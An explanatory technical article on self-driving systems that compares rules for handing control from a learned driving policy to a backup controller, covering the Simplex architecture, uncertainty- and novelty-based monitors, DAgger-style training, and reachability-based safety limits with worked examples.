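# When a self-driving system should hand control from a learned driving policy to a backup controller

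## Two controllers and the choice between them

A self-driving system turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. Many current designs do most of this with a neural network, called a learned driving policy, which learns by imitating recorded human driving or by trial and error in simulation. A learned policy can drive well for hours and then make a serious mistake without any outward warning. Many designs therefore add a second, usually simpler controller that can take over, and they need a rule for deciding which controller drives.

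Suppose a learned policy is driving a car toward a junction on a green light and plans to go straight across, but a car on the cross street runs its red light. Should the system carry out the plan, or hand control to the backup controller, which would brake? *Traffic Scenarios*, the test list of the driving simulator CARLA, includes this conflict, and ScenarioRunner's *List of Supported Scenarios* has a variant in which the other vehicle waits at the junction before going through on red. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) describes a similar real crash from March 2025. A self-driving car was crossing on green at about 23 mph when a car from the cross street slowed, then turned left into its lane. The self-driving car braked, but the gap was too short to avoid a crash.

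At such a moment, the learned policy usually produces a short path made of waypoints, which are positions for the car over the next few seconds. A simple tracking program converts them into steering and pedal commands. The waypoints include no indication of whether they are good or bad. Training by imitation adjusts the network until its paths resemble those of the human drivers in the recordings. The resemblance tends to be close where the recordings hold thousands of similar moments. Ordinary driving includes few red-light runners, so training has done little to shape the network's output for them, but the network still produces a path. Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that engineers should judge the competence of the whole robot under such inputs,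 not just that of the learned model.

Thin coverage does not explain every failure, though. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, and tested the result in reconstructions of real scenes. Over three training runs, the final policy had 44 at-fault front collisions. Nine of its ten left-turn collisions were with crossing or oncoming traffic. In 31 of the 35 collisions where the human driver's timing was known, the policy was ahead of the human, by a median of two seconds. Left turns across traffic are common, but the policy went too early, and a speed floor in the surrounding software may have contributed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) found something similar at a yield sign. In some tests, a policy called InterFuser started from rest and kept moving into the junction despite an arriving vehicle.

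### The Simplex arrangement

The practice of pairing a capable but untrusted controller with a simpler, trusted one predates neural driving and goes back to a problem in factories. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a line manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had taken the whole process down. The usual protection against computer faults was to run copies of the software on several machines and follow the majority output. This created what they call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the machines, the vote cancels the improvement, however good it is. If they upgrade the majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails.

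They solved this by no longer comparing outputs. Two controllers may issue quite different commands, provided that both keep the plant within its requirements. They instead sorted the plant's possible states into operational states, mishap states, which involve damage or injury, and hazardous states, which are neither. In their design, called Simplex, the new software runs the plant while a trusted safety controller stands by, ready to take over if the plant leaves the operational region. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control program, inserting whatever bugs they liked. They reported that the changes could improve the balancing but could not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to equipment that deposits thin films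 in semiconductor manufacturing.

Sha later called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with sorting. Engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They set a timer and let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, remove or alter any item. If it finishes in time and a quick check confirms that the list is in order, they use its answer. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the list. The combination always sorts correctly, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

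Unlike a sorted list, a control command often can't be checked for correctness, but one can check whether the system would still be recoverable after the command. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and give every other command the "benefit of doubt". He saw the same principle in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary one can stabilise.

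The version for neural networks keeps these parts. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe a high-performance controller that carries no guarantee, a safe controller that performs simple operations such as a halt, and a monitor that chooses between them. The learned controller drives by default. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives a reason for pairing controllers of different kinds: copies of a learned component tend to share its design faults. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, write the monitor's decision for a small delivery robot as a formula:

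$$D(x) = \begin{cases} C_p(x) & \text{if } x' \in S \text{ and } t \ge t_{HA} + T_d \\ C_a(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here x is the robot's current state, C_p is the learned controller and C_a is the backup. x′ is the state predicted one control step ahead if the learned command is carried out. S is the set of states from which the backup can still stabilise the robot and meet its safety requirements, in this case staying within one metre of the planned path. Under the second condition, the backup keeps control for at least a period T_d after a switch at time t_HA before handing back control, so that the two controllers do not alternate rapidly.

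The formula chooses a controller only by whether the learned controller's next command keeps the robot inside S, however well or badly the network was trained. The strength of Simplex is that its guarantee therefore needs no theory of when networks fail. But the formula also assumes that x is known and that the monitor can predict x′. A pendulum's angle is easy to measure. At the junction, the relevant state includes the other car, its speed and what its driver will do next, and a car typically relies on neural networks to estimate these too. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that classical monitors work where engineers can measure the state and formalise the hazard, but that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to networks. Simulation can hide this difficulty. *Causal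 Scene Narration* (2026) put a Simplex monitor around a driving model that takes in images and language, but its backup was a rule-based planner with access to the true state of every other road user, which no car on a public road has.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain, dangerous

If the monitor cannot reliably determine the state, it may help to watch the learned policy for signs that it cannot handle the situation. Much of the literature takes this approach, but often conflates three questions: whether the situation is unfamiliar (unlike the training data), whether the policy is uncertain about its output, and whether the particular manoeuvre is dangerous. These questions are easy to confuse because they often have the same answer.

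A network can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows this with networks that label small images. Brightening the test images made them less like the training data and lowered one network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so an alarm that rejected every brightened image would have discarded four correct answers for each wrong one. The same network also mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 images on which it had trained. Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. Even when the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object absent from training, the easiest case for such a detector, it typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. Driving is very different from labelling small images, but the same reasoning applies, because whether an input is unfamiliar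 depends only on the data, while the errors depend on the network.

Uncertainty is closer to what a monitor needs because it concerns the particular policy and output. Common methods estimate it by comparing the outputs of several networks, or of one network run repeatedly with random changes. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated drives by the policy's uncertainty. In the most uncertain tenth, 14.96% ended in failure, meaning a collision, a departure from the road or a failure to finish, compared with 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth. Uncertainty therefore helps predict failure, but some of the most confident drives still failed and about 85% of the most uncertain ones ended well.

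The danger of a planned path depends on the manoeuvre and its surroundings, so a path can look just like good human driving and still lead into another car. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) measured how far a policy's planned paths lay from the relevant human path. The median distance was 1.2 metres in drives that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in completed drives, so the plans from the failed drives were more human-like. Conversely, a system may wrongly forecast another vehicle's movement without any consequence for its own plan. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) proposes a detector that ignores such errors and triggers only when the outcome is significantly worse for the planned drive than the forecast implied.

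At the junction, the light is green, the road is dry and the lane ahead is clear. The scene may resemble thousands in the training data, so the policy may produce its path with high confidence, even though the path is dangerous because of where another car will be in two seconds. A hay bale on an empty country road is an unusual scene, and the policy may be uncertain whether to pass it on the left or the right, although either would be fine.

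### Four rules and two errors

A designer choosing a rule can group unfamiliarity and uncertainty as reasons to distrust the policy, and treat danger as the breach of a safety limit, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles. The trust rule uses the backup when the monitor judges the policy unreliable in the present situation. The limit rule uses it when the planned manoeuvre would breach the limit, however confident the policy is. The designer can also combine these two conditions. The either rule uses the backup when at least one condition is met, and the both rule uses it only when both are met. The table shows which controller is in charge under each rule.

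| Trust in the policy | Safety limit | Trust rule | Limit rule | Either rule | Both rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Kept | Learned policy | Learned policy | Learned policy | Learned policy |
| High | Breached | Learned policy | Backup | Backup | Learned policy |
| Low | Kept | Backup | Learned policy | Backup | Learned policy |
| Low | Breached | Backup | Backup | Backup | Backup |

The rules disagree only when one alarm goes off without the other. In the red-light case with a confident policy, trust is high and the limit is breached if the system has detected the other car, yet the trust rule and the both rule let the car drive on. With the hay bale, trust is low but the limit is not breached, so the trust rule and the either rule stop a car that would have been fine.

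Whether a rule hands over control at a limit or out of distrust of the learned policy, it compares a number with a threshold that somebody chose. *InterFuserDVS* (2026) checks the planned path against predicted obstacle positions at six moments over the next two seconds, takes the smallest clearance minus a buffer, and brakes hard if the result is below 3 or the car's speed, whichever is larger. The obstacle positions come from the learned model's own output, so a car that the model has missed does not trigger the alarm. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) triggers a safety rule when the speeds that its model proposes vary too much. In its tests, thresholds between 0.3 and 0.4 scored best. Dario and colleagues flag an image as unfamiliar when its brightness, or one of three other properties, falls among the most extreme values of the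 training set, and somebody must also choose that cutoff, for instance the outermost 1%. Choosing between these rules therefore means deciding what the monitor should measure as well as where to set the threshold.

Wherever the line is drawn, the monitor can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm, switching to the backup when the learned policy would have handled the situation, or it can miss a failure, letting through a harmful action by the learned policy. Dario and colleagues measure the first as availability cost, the proportion of safe situations that the monitor wrongly rejects, and the second as residual hazard, the proportion of dangerous situations that it accepts. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, likewise defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong outputs and accepts right ones, whether or not the input was familiar.

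In the simulated drives above, a monitor that called the backup for the most uncertain tenth, about 11,300 drives, would have intervened in about 1,700 that were going to fail and about 9,600 that were not. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but also catch fewer failures. When two alarms are combined with their thresholds unchanged, the either rule catches every failure that at least one of them would have caught, but it also produces the false alarms of both. The both rule has the fewest false alarms and the most missed failures.

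How bad each error is depends on what the backup does after it takes control, since needless hard braking in traffic has its own risks. Designers take four broad approaches: switch to the backup when the policy is not trusted, switch when the manoeuvre breaks a limit, keep the conventional controller in charge until the learned one proves better, or choose at each moment whichever controller has the lower expected cost.

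## Deferring when the learned policy is not trusted

The argument for the trust rule is based on how learned policies fail. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that recordings of an expert driver contain only the situations the expert gets into. A small steering error puts the car in a slightly different situation, where the policy may not have learned how to recover, so its behaviour becomes unpredictable. If many failures begin this way, a monitor that detects when the car is in a situation unlike those in the policy's training data can act before any danger is visible. For example, a car that enters roadworks with strange lane markings can slow down while the nearest obstacle is still fifty metres away, and the monitor doesn't have to predict what the car might hit.

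The rule also lets a capable policy keep control. A policy trained on thousands of tight merges may safely pass closer to other cars than a fixed limit would allow. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) warns that fixed safety filters can restrict reliable decisions, while a policy without any estimate of its uncertainty may be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Under the trust rule, a slow or clumsy backup does not make driving worse on roads familiar to the policy, provided that the monitor can compute a numerical measure of distrust many times a second.

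### Four ways to measure distrust

One method trains several networks, together called an ensemble, to do the same job. They start from different random settings and sometimes learn from different parts of the data. Where recordings are plentiful, training pulls all the networks towards the same answer. Elsewhere nothing holds them together, so their outputs tend to drift apart. While the car drives, every network receives the same camera image and the monitor calculates how far their outputs spread:

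$$\bar a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i, \qquad V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (a_i - \bar a)^2$$

Here a_i is the steering angle from network i, ā is the average of all N angles, and V is their variance. Suppose five networks give −1, 0, 0, 1 and 0 degrees. The average is 0, the squared distances from it add up to 2, and the variance is 2/5 = 0.4. In another scene they give −8, 7, 1, 6 and −6 degrees. The average is again 0, but the squared distances add up to 186 and the variance is 37.2. A car that followed the average would steer straight ahead in both scenes. A monitor with a threshold of, for example, 5 would accept the first command and call the backup for the second.

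The second set of angles could come from the hay bale on the country road. Two networks steer one way around it, two steer the other way, and one steers almost straight at it. The average angle would steer the car into the bale, so the variance is a good reason not to follow the average, even though most of the networks would steer around the bale.

Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one. Dropout gets a similar spread of answers from a single network. Engineers first used it in training, switching off a random selection of units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. To estimate doubt while the car drives, the program passes the same image through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and measures how much the answers vary. Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation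 learning for model predictive control*, used dropout in a simulated rally car. They note that an accurate estimate takes many runs, which is slow if the computer does them one after another.

A novelty measure compares the present situation with the training data directly. The program describes the situation as a list of numbers, such as the car's speed and its distance from other vehicles, and looks for the most similar list in the recordings. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) sets the threshold at three times the average distance between a recorded situation and its nearest neighbour. If that average is 2 units, a situation more than 6 units from every recorded one counts as unfamiliar.

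Engineers can also add an output to the network and train it to indicate confidence. In *CARIL*, Delavari, Khalil and Kwon (2025) divide the steering range into 11 bins. One output of their network gives an exact steering angle and the other assigns a probability to each bin. The policy counts as confident if one bin has a probability of at least 0.9. This takes much less computation than an ensemble because it needs only one run of one network. But training shapes the confidence output only where there are data. Chernova and Veloso give the example of training points that form a ring, where many classifiers would be most confident in the empty middle, far from every point. They therefore test distance from the training data and confidence separately, each with its own threshold.

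### Doubt that more data can remove

Chernova and Veloso also used two tests because some situations are unfamiliar, while others are ambiguous because the teacher did different things in states that look alike to the learner. Later work on driving similarly distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the scene. According to Lee and colleagues, unlimited data would remove epistemic uncertainty, while removing aleatoric uncertainty would take unlimited sensing. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, give a junction with a blocked view as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no amount of training would let the policy detect a car coming from behind the obstruction.

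Disagreement in an ensemble mostly reflects the first kind. To estimate the second, Lee and colleagues train the network to output a variance σ² along with its predicted command μ. For each recorded example, where the expert chose the command y, the training penalty is:

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2$$

The first term is large when the network predicts a small variance but misses the expert's command, and the second is large when it predicts a large variance everywhere. For a fixed error, the penalty is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so over many similar scenes the network learns how far its prediction usually is from the expert's command.

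With an ensemble of such networks, the total variance is the average of their σ² values plus the variance of their predictions. At the blocked junction, five networks might again predict −1, 0, 0, 1 and 0 degrees, but each with a σ² of 25. The total is 25.4, and nearly all of it comes from the scene. The source of the variance affects whether switching to the backup will help. If the policy lacks data, a backup that doesn't depend on such data may well drive better. If a hedge hides the cross street, the backup can't see through it either, and helps only if it approaches more slowly.

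### From requesting help to monitoring a driver

These measures come largely from research on teaching robots, where the practical problem is when to involve the teacher. In confidence-based autonomy, which Chernova and Veloso introduced in 2009, the robot acts alone at each step if the situation is close enough to past demonstrations and its classifier is confident enough. Otherwise it stops and requests a demonstration, which it adds to its data. In a simulated driving task, this took fewer demonstrations than letting the teacher decide when to give them. But Chernova and Veloso also found that the teacher's corrections of the robot's mistakes were critical to good final performance, so the confidence test had let some mistakes through. The method also requires the robot to pause while it waits, which a car on a motorway cannot do.

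A later method, DAgger, lets the learned policy do some of the driving during training, while an expert supplies the right action for every situation the car reaches. This teaches the policy to recover from its own errors, but it is tiring for a human expert and can be dangerous if the policy is still bad. Zhang and Cho's version, SafeDAgger, adds a small second network that predicts whether the policy's steering is about to differ from the expert's by more than a set amount, in which case the expert drives. They set the threshold at a squared difference of 0.0025, which is a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, and did not include braking in the test. About 78% of the training examples fell within the threshold.

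Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a racing simulator, on three tracks that the policy had not seen in training. When the second network selected between the policy and the expert, a policy trained by plain imitation drove perfectly, and the expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three more rounds of training, the policy drove perfectly without the expert. But the expert was a rule-based program with access to the exact position and speed of every car, so the result depends on a backup that is almost always right. The frames the second network flagged mostly showed other cars or the start of a sharp bend, which suggests that it had learned to recognise difficult driving more than unfamiliar scenes.

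SafeDAgger's discrepancy test needs either the expert's action or a prediction of it. A human expert provides no action to compare until they take the wheel, so Zhang and Cho trained a network to predict the difference. They argue that telling safe moments from unsafe ones is easier than driving. A car with a rule-based backup could instead run both controllers all the time and compare their commands, but a difference does not show which one is wrong. If the learned policy drives better than the backup, the comparison will count some of its best decisions as errors. The designers of Simplex gave up comparing outputs because of this problem.

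In *DropoutDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) describe another problem with a fixed discrepancy threshold. The same deviation from the expert may be harmless on an open road and disastrous next to a wall. They could not measure the distance to danger directly, so they used the policy's uncertainty instead. Their method runs the network repeatedly with dropout and lets the policy act only if a large enough share of the resulting actions are close to the expert's.

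The steering angles above show the difference. Suppose the expert steers straight ahead, the tolerance is 2 degrees, and at least 60% of the answers must fall within it. The second set averages 0, which matches the expert, so a discrepancy test on the average would let the policy drive. But only one of its five angles is within 2 degrees of the expert's, so DropoutDAgger would give control to the expert. All five angles in the first set pass. In a task with a simulated running robot, DropoutDAgger was the only method that let the learner act without lowering the joint score of learner and expert. In a simpler task, where a simulated car had to find its way out of a room using noisy distance readings, SafeDAgger's test also kept the joint score high, but the learner ended up worse.

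A year later, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, separated the two tests and replaced dropout with an ensemble. The learner acts only if the ensemble's variance is below one threshold and its average action is close enough to the expert's. The expert acts if either test fails, as in an either rule, although the second test measures distance from the expert's action rather than a breached safety limit. They chose the ensemble after fitting several models to eight points on a wavy curve. They wanted uncertainty estimates like those of a Gaussian process, a statistical method that becomes less certain away from its data but is too slow for large problems. Judged by eye, the ensembles came closest, which is weak evidence that they would also be better in a car.

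The main experiments compared doubt with discrepancy. On a simulated pendulum, the thresholds were set so that both tests let the learner act in the same share of all possible states. Under the doubt test these states were close to the training data, whereas under the discrepancy test they were scattered, sometimes in dangerous regions where the learner's output happened to match the expert's. On the running robot, over 100 repetitions of each setting, the doubt test produced a better learner for the same loss in joint score. It did so even though the discrepancy test was an ideal version that used the expert's real action instead of SafeDAgger's prediction of it. Using both tests always raised the joint score.

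The result depends on Menda and colleagues' stated assumption that the expert keeps well away from danger, so that unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous. They acknowledge that this fails at "bottlenecks", where the expert often has to pass close to danger. Driving has many of these. A narrow street between parked cars may be on every route in the training data, and a small error there still ends in a collision. The doubt test alone permits any deviation from the expert, however large, as long as the scene is familiar enough. Menda and colleagues list "the conflation of safety and familiarity" as a problem for future work.

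### Where the threshold comes from

*EnsembleDAgger* leaves the choice of thresholds to the user. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) learns a threshold from human drivers. A person watches the learned policy drive, takes the wheel when the situation looks unsafe, steers the car back to safety and returns control. The program records an ensemble's doubt at each takeover. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of these values, because the policy is close to its final form by then.

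Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold on a simulated two-lane road with parked cars about 30 metres apart. Starting from states below the threshold, the finished policy had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre. Starting from states above it, the policy had about 7.5 collisions and 12 road departures per kilometre. However, the range of starting positions was 12 metres wide and the road only 6, so the second group may have included cars that were already off the road. They also trained a policy on a real car with simulated obstacles, but there they used the threshold only to map which positions were risky. They left switching to a backup at that threshold for future work.

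A threshold set at the average doubt can also miss situations in which the human took over. If the doubt at the last four takeovers was 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the threshold would be 0.4, and the monitor would not have reacted at the first two. People can take over too late, which makes the threshold too high if doubt keeps rising as a situation gets worse. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that delays arose naturally when experts supervised a policy, so the researchers asked the experts afterwards how critical each situation had become.

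Lee and colleagues instead chose thresholds by trial and error. Their program draws a set of candidate thresholds at random, tries each one in simulation, keeps those with the highest reward and draws the next set from around them. The backup, an optimising planner with full knowledge of the car's state, nearly always does better than the network, so a reward for success alone would favour a threshold of zero, at which the network never drives. The reward is therefore one point for every time step the network drives, plus a bonus for success equal to the total number of steps in the run. No failed run can then outscore a successful one, and among successful runs, the one that uses the network longest scores highest.

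This worked in simulation. When a cart suddenly became lighter while the network was balancing a pole on it, the learned threshold brought in the planner early enough to keep the pole from falling. In the rally car, at 5 metres per second, the network handed over in time to avoid a kind of obstacle it had never encountered. But the algorithm as written starts checking the threshold only after the disturbance appears, so it never penalises a threshold for false alarms during normal driving, which would make up most of the time on a real road.

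In the rally car tests, Lee and colleagues also report that uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal". During a half-second delay, a car travels 2.5 metres at 5 metres per second and about 15 metres at motorway speed. The late rise weakens the claim that distrust gives early warning, at least for a measure based on the current image. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) lists monitors based on ensembles, novelty, learned safety classifiers and newer generative networks, and notes that this research rarely examines when to take over separately from whether to take over. In the pole-balancing task, Lee and colleagues also found that uncertainty grew with the size of a new object in the image and was extremely sensitive to its colour. They converted the images to grey because of this sensitivity, since an object's colour usually has nothing to do with the danger.

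### Thresholds that move

The right threshold may also change as a policy improves. Abouelazm and colleagues measure uncertainty from lack of data across all the actions open to the policy, and uncertainty inherent in the scene only for the action it intends to take. They keep a running record of recent values for each kind of uncertainty and set its threshold at a fixed percentile of that record. If either value exceeds its threshold, an expert controller takes over for a short stretch, and a waiting period follows before the next request. In simulated junctions without traffic lights, this raised the policy's success rate by 5 to 7% compared with training without advice.

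The mechanism is designed to guide training and would need changes before it could protect a car on the road. With a threshold at the 90th percentile, each alarm will go off about one moment in ten if conditions stay much the same, however well the policy drives. That is useful in training, where the hardest tenth of situations is always worth an expert's attention. On the road, a good policy would set off constant false alarms, and one that struggled all the time would hand over control too rarely. A compulsory wait between requests would also be dangerous if a second emergency followed the first. Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise use an ensemble to make a learner explore more cautiously in training, then drop it at deployment to save computing time.

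Another design uses unfamiliarity to change how much danger the system tolerates. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a network predicts the next state of the car and its surroundings, and the error of that prediction serves as a measure of unfamiliarity, C. The threshold for predicted danger is then:

$$\tau_t = \tau_{\max} - \rho(C_t)\,(\tau_{\max} - \tau_{\min})$$

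The function ρ normalizes the prediction error using its recent average. If the threshold can range from 0.4 to 0.8, a predicted danger of 0.6 is acceptable in a thoroughly familiar place but triggers a handover in a very unfamiliar one. This partly solves the bottleneck problem, because the system can still react to danger on a familiar street. But the system can compute the prediction error only after the next state arrives, so the measure is always at least one step behind.

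The handover can also be gradual. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) measures the spread of the best candidate paths at the previous step. As the spread grows, the system gives more weight to proposals from a rule-based safety controller and less to those from a learned one. The rule-based controller works directly from the sensor readings, so it is not affected by errors in the learned model's internal representation of the road.

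CARIL, the design with 11 steering bins, mostly responds to low confidence by correcting the policy rather than replacing it. If the confidence output strongly favours one bin and the exact steering angle lies far from it, the program picks an angle from the favoured bin. Delavari and colleagues report that this improved the accuracy of the car's path by up to 50% in simulation. The test routes were in a simulated town that had also supplied training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works in unfamiliar places. When every bin has a probability below 0.5 and the probabilities are widely spread, the program leaves the steering angle unchanged. A trust rule would hand control to the backup in this case. Delavari and colleagues mention a handover to a human as an option, but their correction procedure does not include it.

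All of these thresholds are applied to estimates, so they can be only as reliable as those estimates. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about systems in which the robot requests help. Conformal calibration uses separate test examples to set a threshold that meets a stated error rate. It can control how often an alarm sounds, but it cannot make a poor signal informative.

### Unfamiliar scenes that the policy can handle

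The main objection to the trust rule is that novelty and uncertainty only approximate risk, as Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*. Using these measures often assumes that a network always drives well in some situations and badly in others, which may not be true. A policy may handle an unfamiliar scene well, such as a street covered in autumn leaves, as with the brightened images in the tests by Guérin and colleagues. Janssen and colleagues therefore score each planned path for its actual risk, such as a likely collision or a failure to give way, and use that score to decide when to switch controllers.

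The criticism is valid but limited. *EnsembleDAgger* relies on the expert staying away from danger. Lee and colleagues' network reacted to colour. In the red-light example, an ensemble would not help if all its networks had learned to cross on green.

But a direct risk score depends on information about what is on the road. Janssen and colleagues took the positions of other road users from the learned policy's own object detector and added exact speeds, lane positions and map data from the simulator, as well as information about which vehicles were emergency vehicles. They did not study how to design a separate perception system. On a real road, a pedestrian that the detector missed would add nothing to the score, as with the missed cars in *InterFuserDVS*. The networks in an ensemble might still produce different actions, because their disagreement can come from the image as a whole, even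 if none of them identifies the pedestrian. But an ensemble can also miss the danger if every network ignores the pedestrian and outputs the same decision to keep going.

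## Deferring when the planned manoeuvre breaks a safety limit

The limit rule checks the action the car is about to take. It can therefore stop a confident policy from driving into the path of a car that runs a red light. It also leaves the policy in charge on an unfamiliar street as long as the planned path stays clear of other road users.

Engineers can verify a safety limit without understanding the network, which is probably the best argument for the rule. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) compare the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and set of brakes. The instructor has to see where the student is heading and be able to intervene, but doesn't need to know why the student chose to turn. The researchers' monitor calculates where each command would take the car, so they could use it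 unchanged with a neural network, a program that follows a fixed path and a program that steers for the widest gap.

The alternative is to show by testing that the policy drives safely. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculate how much driving this would take. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. Demonstrating that rate would take more than a million hours of test driving, or 30 million miles at 30 mph. A policy with exactly this accident rate would have more than a one-in-three chance of driving a million hours without a fatal accident. They expect society to demand a rate a thousand times lower, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. A proof about a limit still holds after retraining,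 because the limit does not depend on the network.

Researchers have produced proofs of this kind. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally models one set of driving limits and states safety theorems for two cars moving in the same direction or towards each other. Bombarda et al. verified the rules of a safety shield, a program that replaces a driving agent's action on a simulated highway if it might lead to a collision. Such proofs show that the car stays safe as long as the world behaves as the model assumes. Limits differ mainly in what they assume and how much the monitor must calculate.

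### Whether the backup can still recover

The limit in the Simplex formula is the edge of S, the set of states from which the backup can still keep the vehicle safe. For example, if a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and its backup brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. At that speed, S contains every state in which the obstacle is more than 25 metres away.

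A monitor that let the gap shrink to 25 metres would act too late, because it checks the state only at intervals. Suppose it finds a gap of 25.1 metres and lets the policy continue. By the next check the car has moved on, and may even have accelerated, so the backup no longer has enough room. The state must therefore still be recoverable one control step later, whatever the policy does in between. If T is the length of the step, a the car's strongest acceleration and b the backup's braking, the gap d must satisfy:

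$$d > vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}$$

If the monitor checks 20 times a second and the car accelerates at 3 m/s² between checks, the required gap at 20 m/s grows from 25 to 26.4 metres. With two checks a second, it would be 39.3 metres. A monitor that checks less often therefore needs a larger minimum gap, even if the policy drives just as well.

A vehicle that also steers has a set S with several dimensions, which engineers usually have to approximate. To keep the guarantee, the approximation must lie inside the true set, so the monitor will sometimes switch to the backup earlier than necessary. In tests on a delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues kept the deviation from the path below 0.9 metres, within the one-metre limit. With one good learned controller, the robot's average speed was almost the same as under that controller alone, so the monitor hardly had to act. With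 worse controllers, the robot was safe but slower. They note that a larger approximation of S would leave the learned controller in charge for longer. The robot was also slower because the backup had to stay in control for a minimum time after a switch, which reached 12.45 seconds.

### Every position the car could occupy

Reachability analysis calculates all the positions the car could occupy within a set time, rather than one predicted path. The calculation uses bounds on quantities that engineers do not know exactly, such as friction or the motor's response. It does not consider what the backup controller can do.

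Musau and colleagues applied it to one-tenth-scale racing cars, mostly in simulation. Twenty times a second, their program calculates where the car would go if it held the controller's latest command for one second, and covers those positions with rectangles. It does the same for the other cars, using their current speed and direction. If the car's rectangles touch an obstacle, a wall or another car's rectangles, the backup takes over. One second was long enough for the small car to stop from its top speed of 1.5 m/s. A full-size car braking at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 2.5 seconds, which gives other drivers much more time to change speed or direction.

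The rectangles always cover somewhat more than the true set of positions, so an overlap may be a false alarm, but if nothing overlaps, no collision can happen within the horizon under the model's assumptions. The program has 25 milliseconds for each check and uses any spare time to repeat the calculation with steps half as long, which makes the rectangles fit more closely. On the small car's own computer it took about 10 milliseconds on average, so checking this kind of limit does not require an expensive computer, at least for a simple vehicle model.

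With the monitor and backup, two of the three controllers collided in fewer runs and the third collided in more. Each controller drove 60 simulated one-minute runs without the backup and 60 with it. The neural network, which had learned to steer from camera images on a track without obstacles, collided in 41 runs without the backup and 12 with it. For the path-following program, the number of runs with collisions fell from 34 to none. For the gap-following program, which had performed best without the backup, it rose from 6 to 10. All ten of those collisions happened at the lowest speed with the fewest other cars, a setting in which the program had not collided without the backup.

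Musau and colleagues write that collisions decreased for this controller too, but the rates in their tables add up to an increase. The reason may be the backup, a cautious version of the same gap-following program that was limited to 0.3 m/s while the other cars drove at 0.5 m/s. Musau and colleagues chose not to verify the backup formally, and a guarantee about when to switch does not ensure that the backup itself is safe.

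In later tests, looking much further ahead removed all the remaining collisions, but the backup then had to drive far more of the time. No finite horizon can rule out every crash, because another car may suddenly swerve across and leave the self-driving car with no path that avoids a collision.

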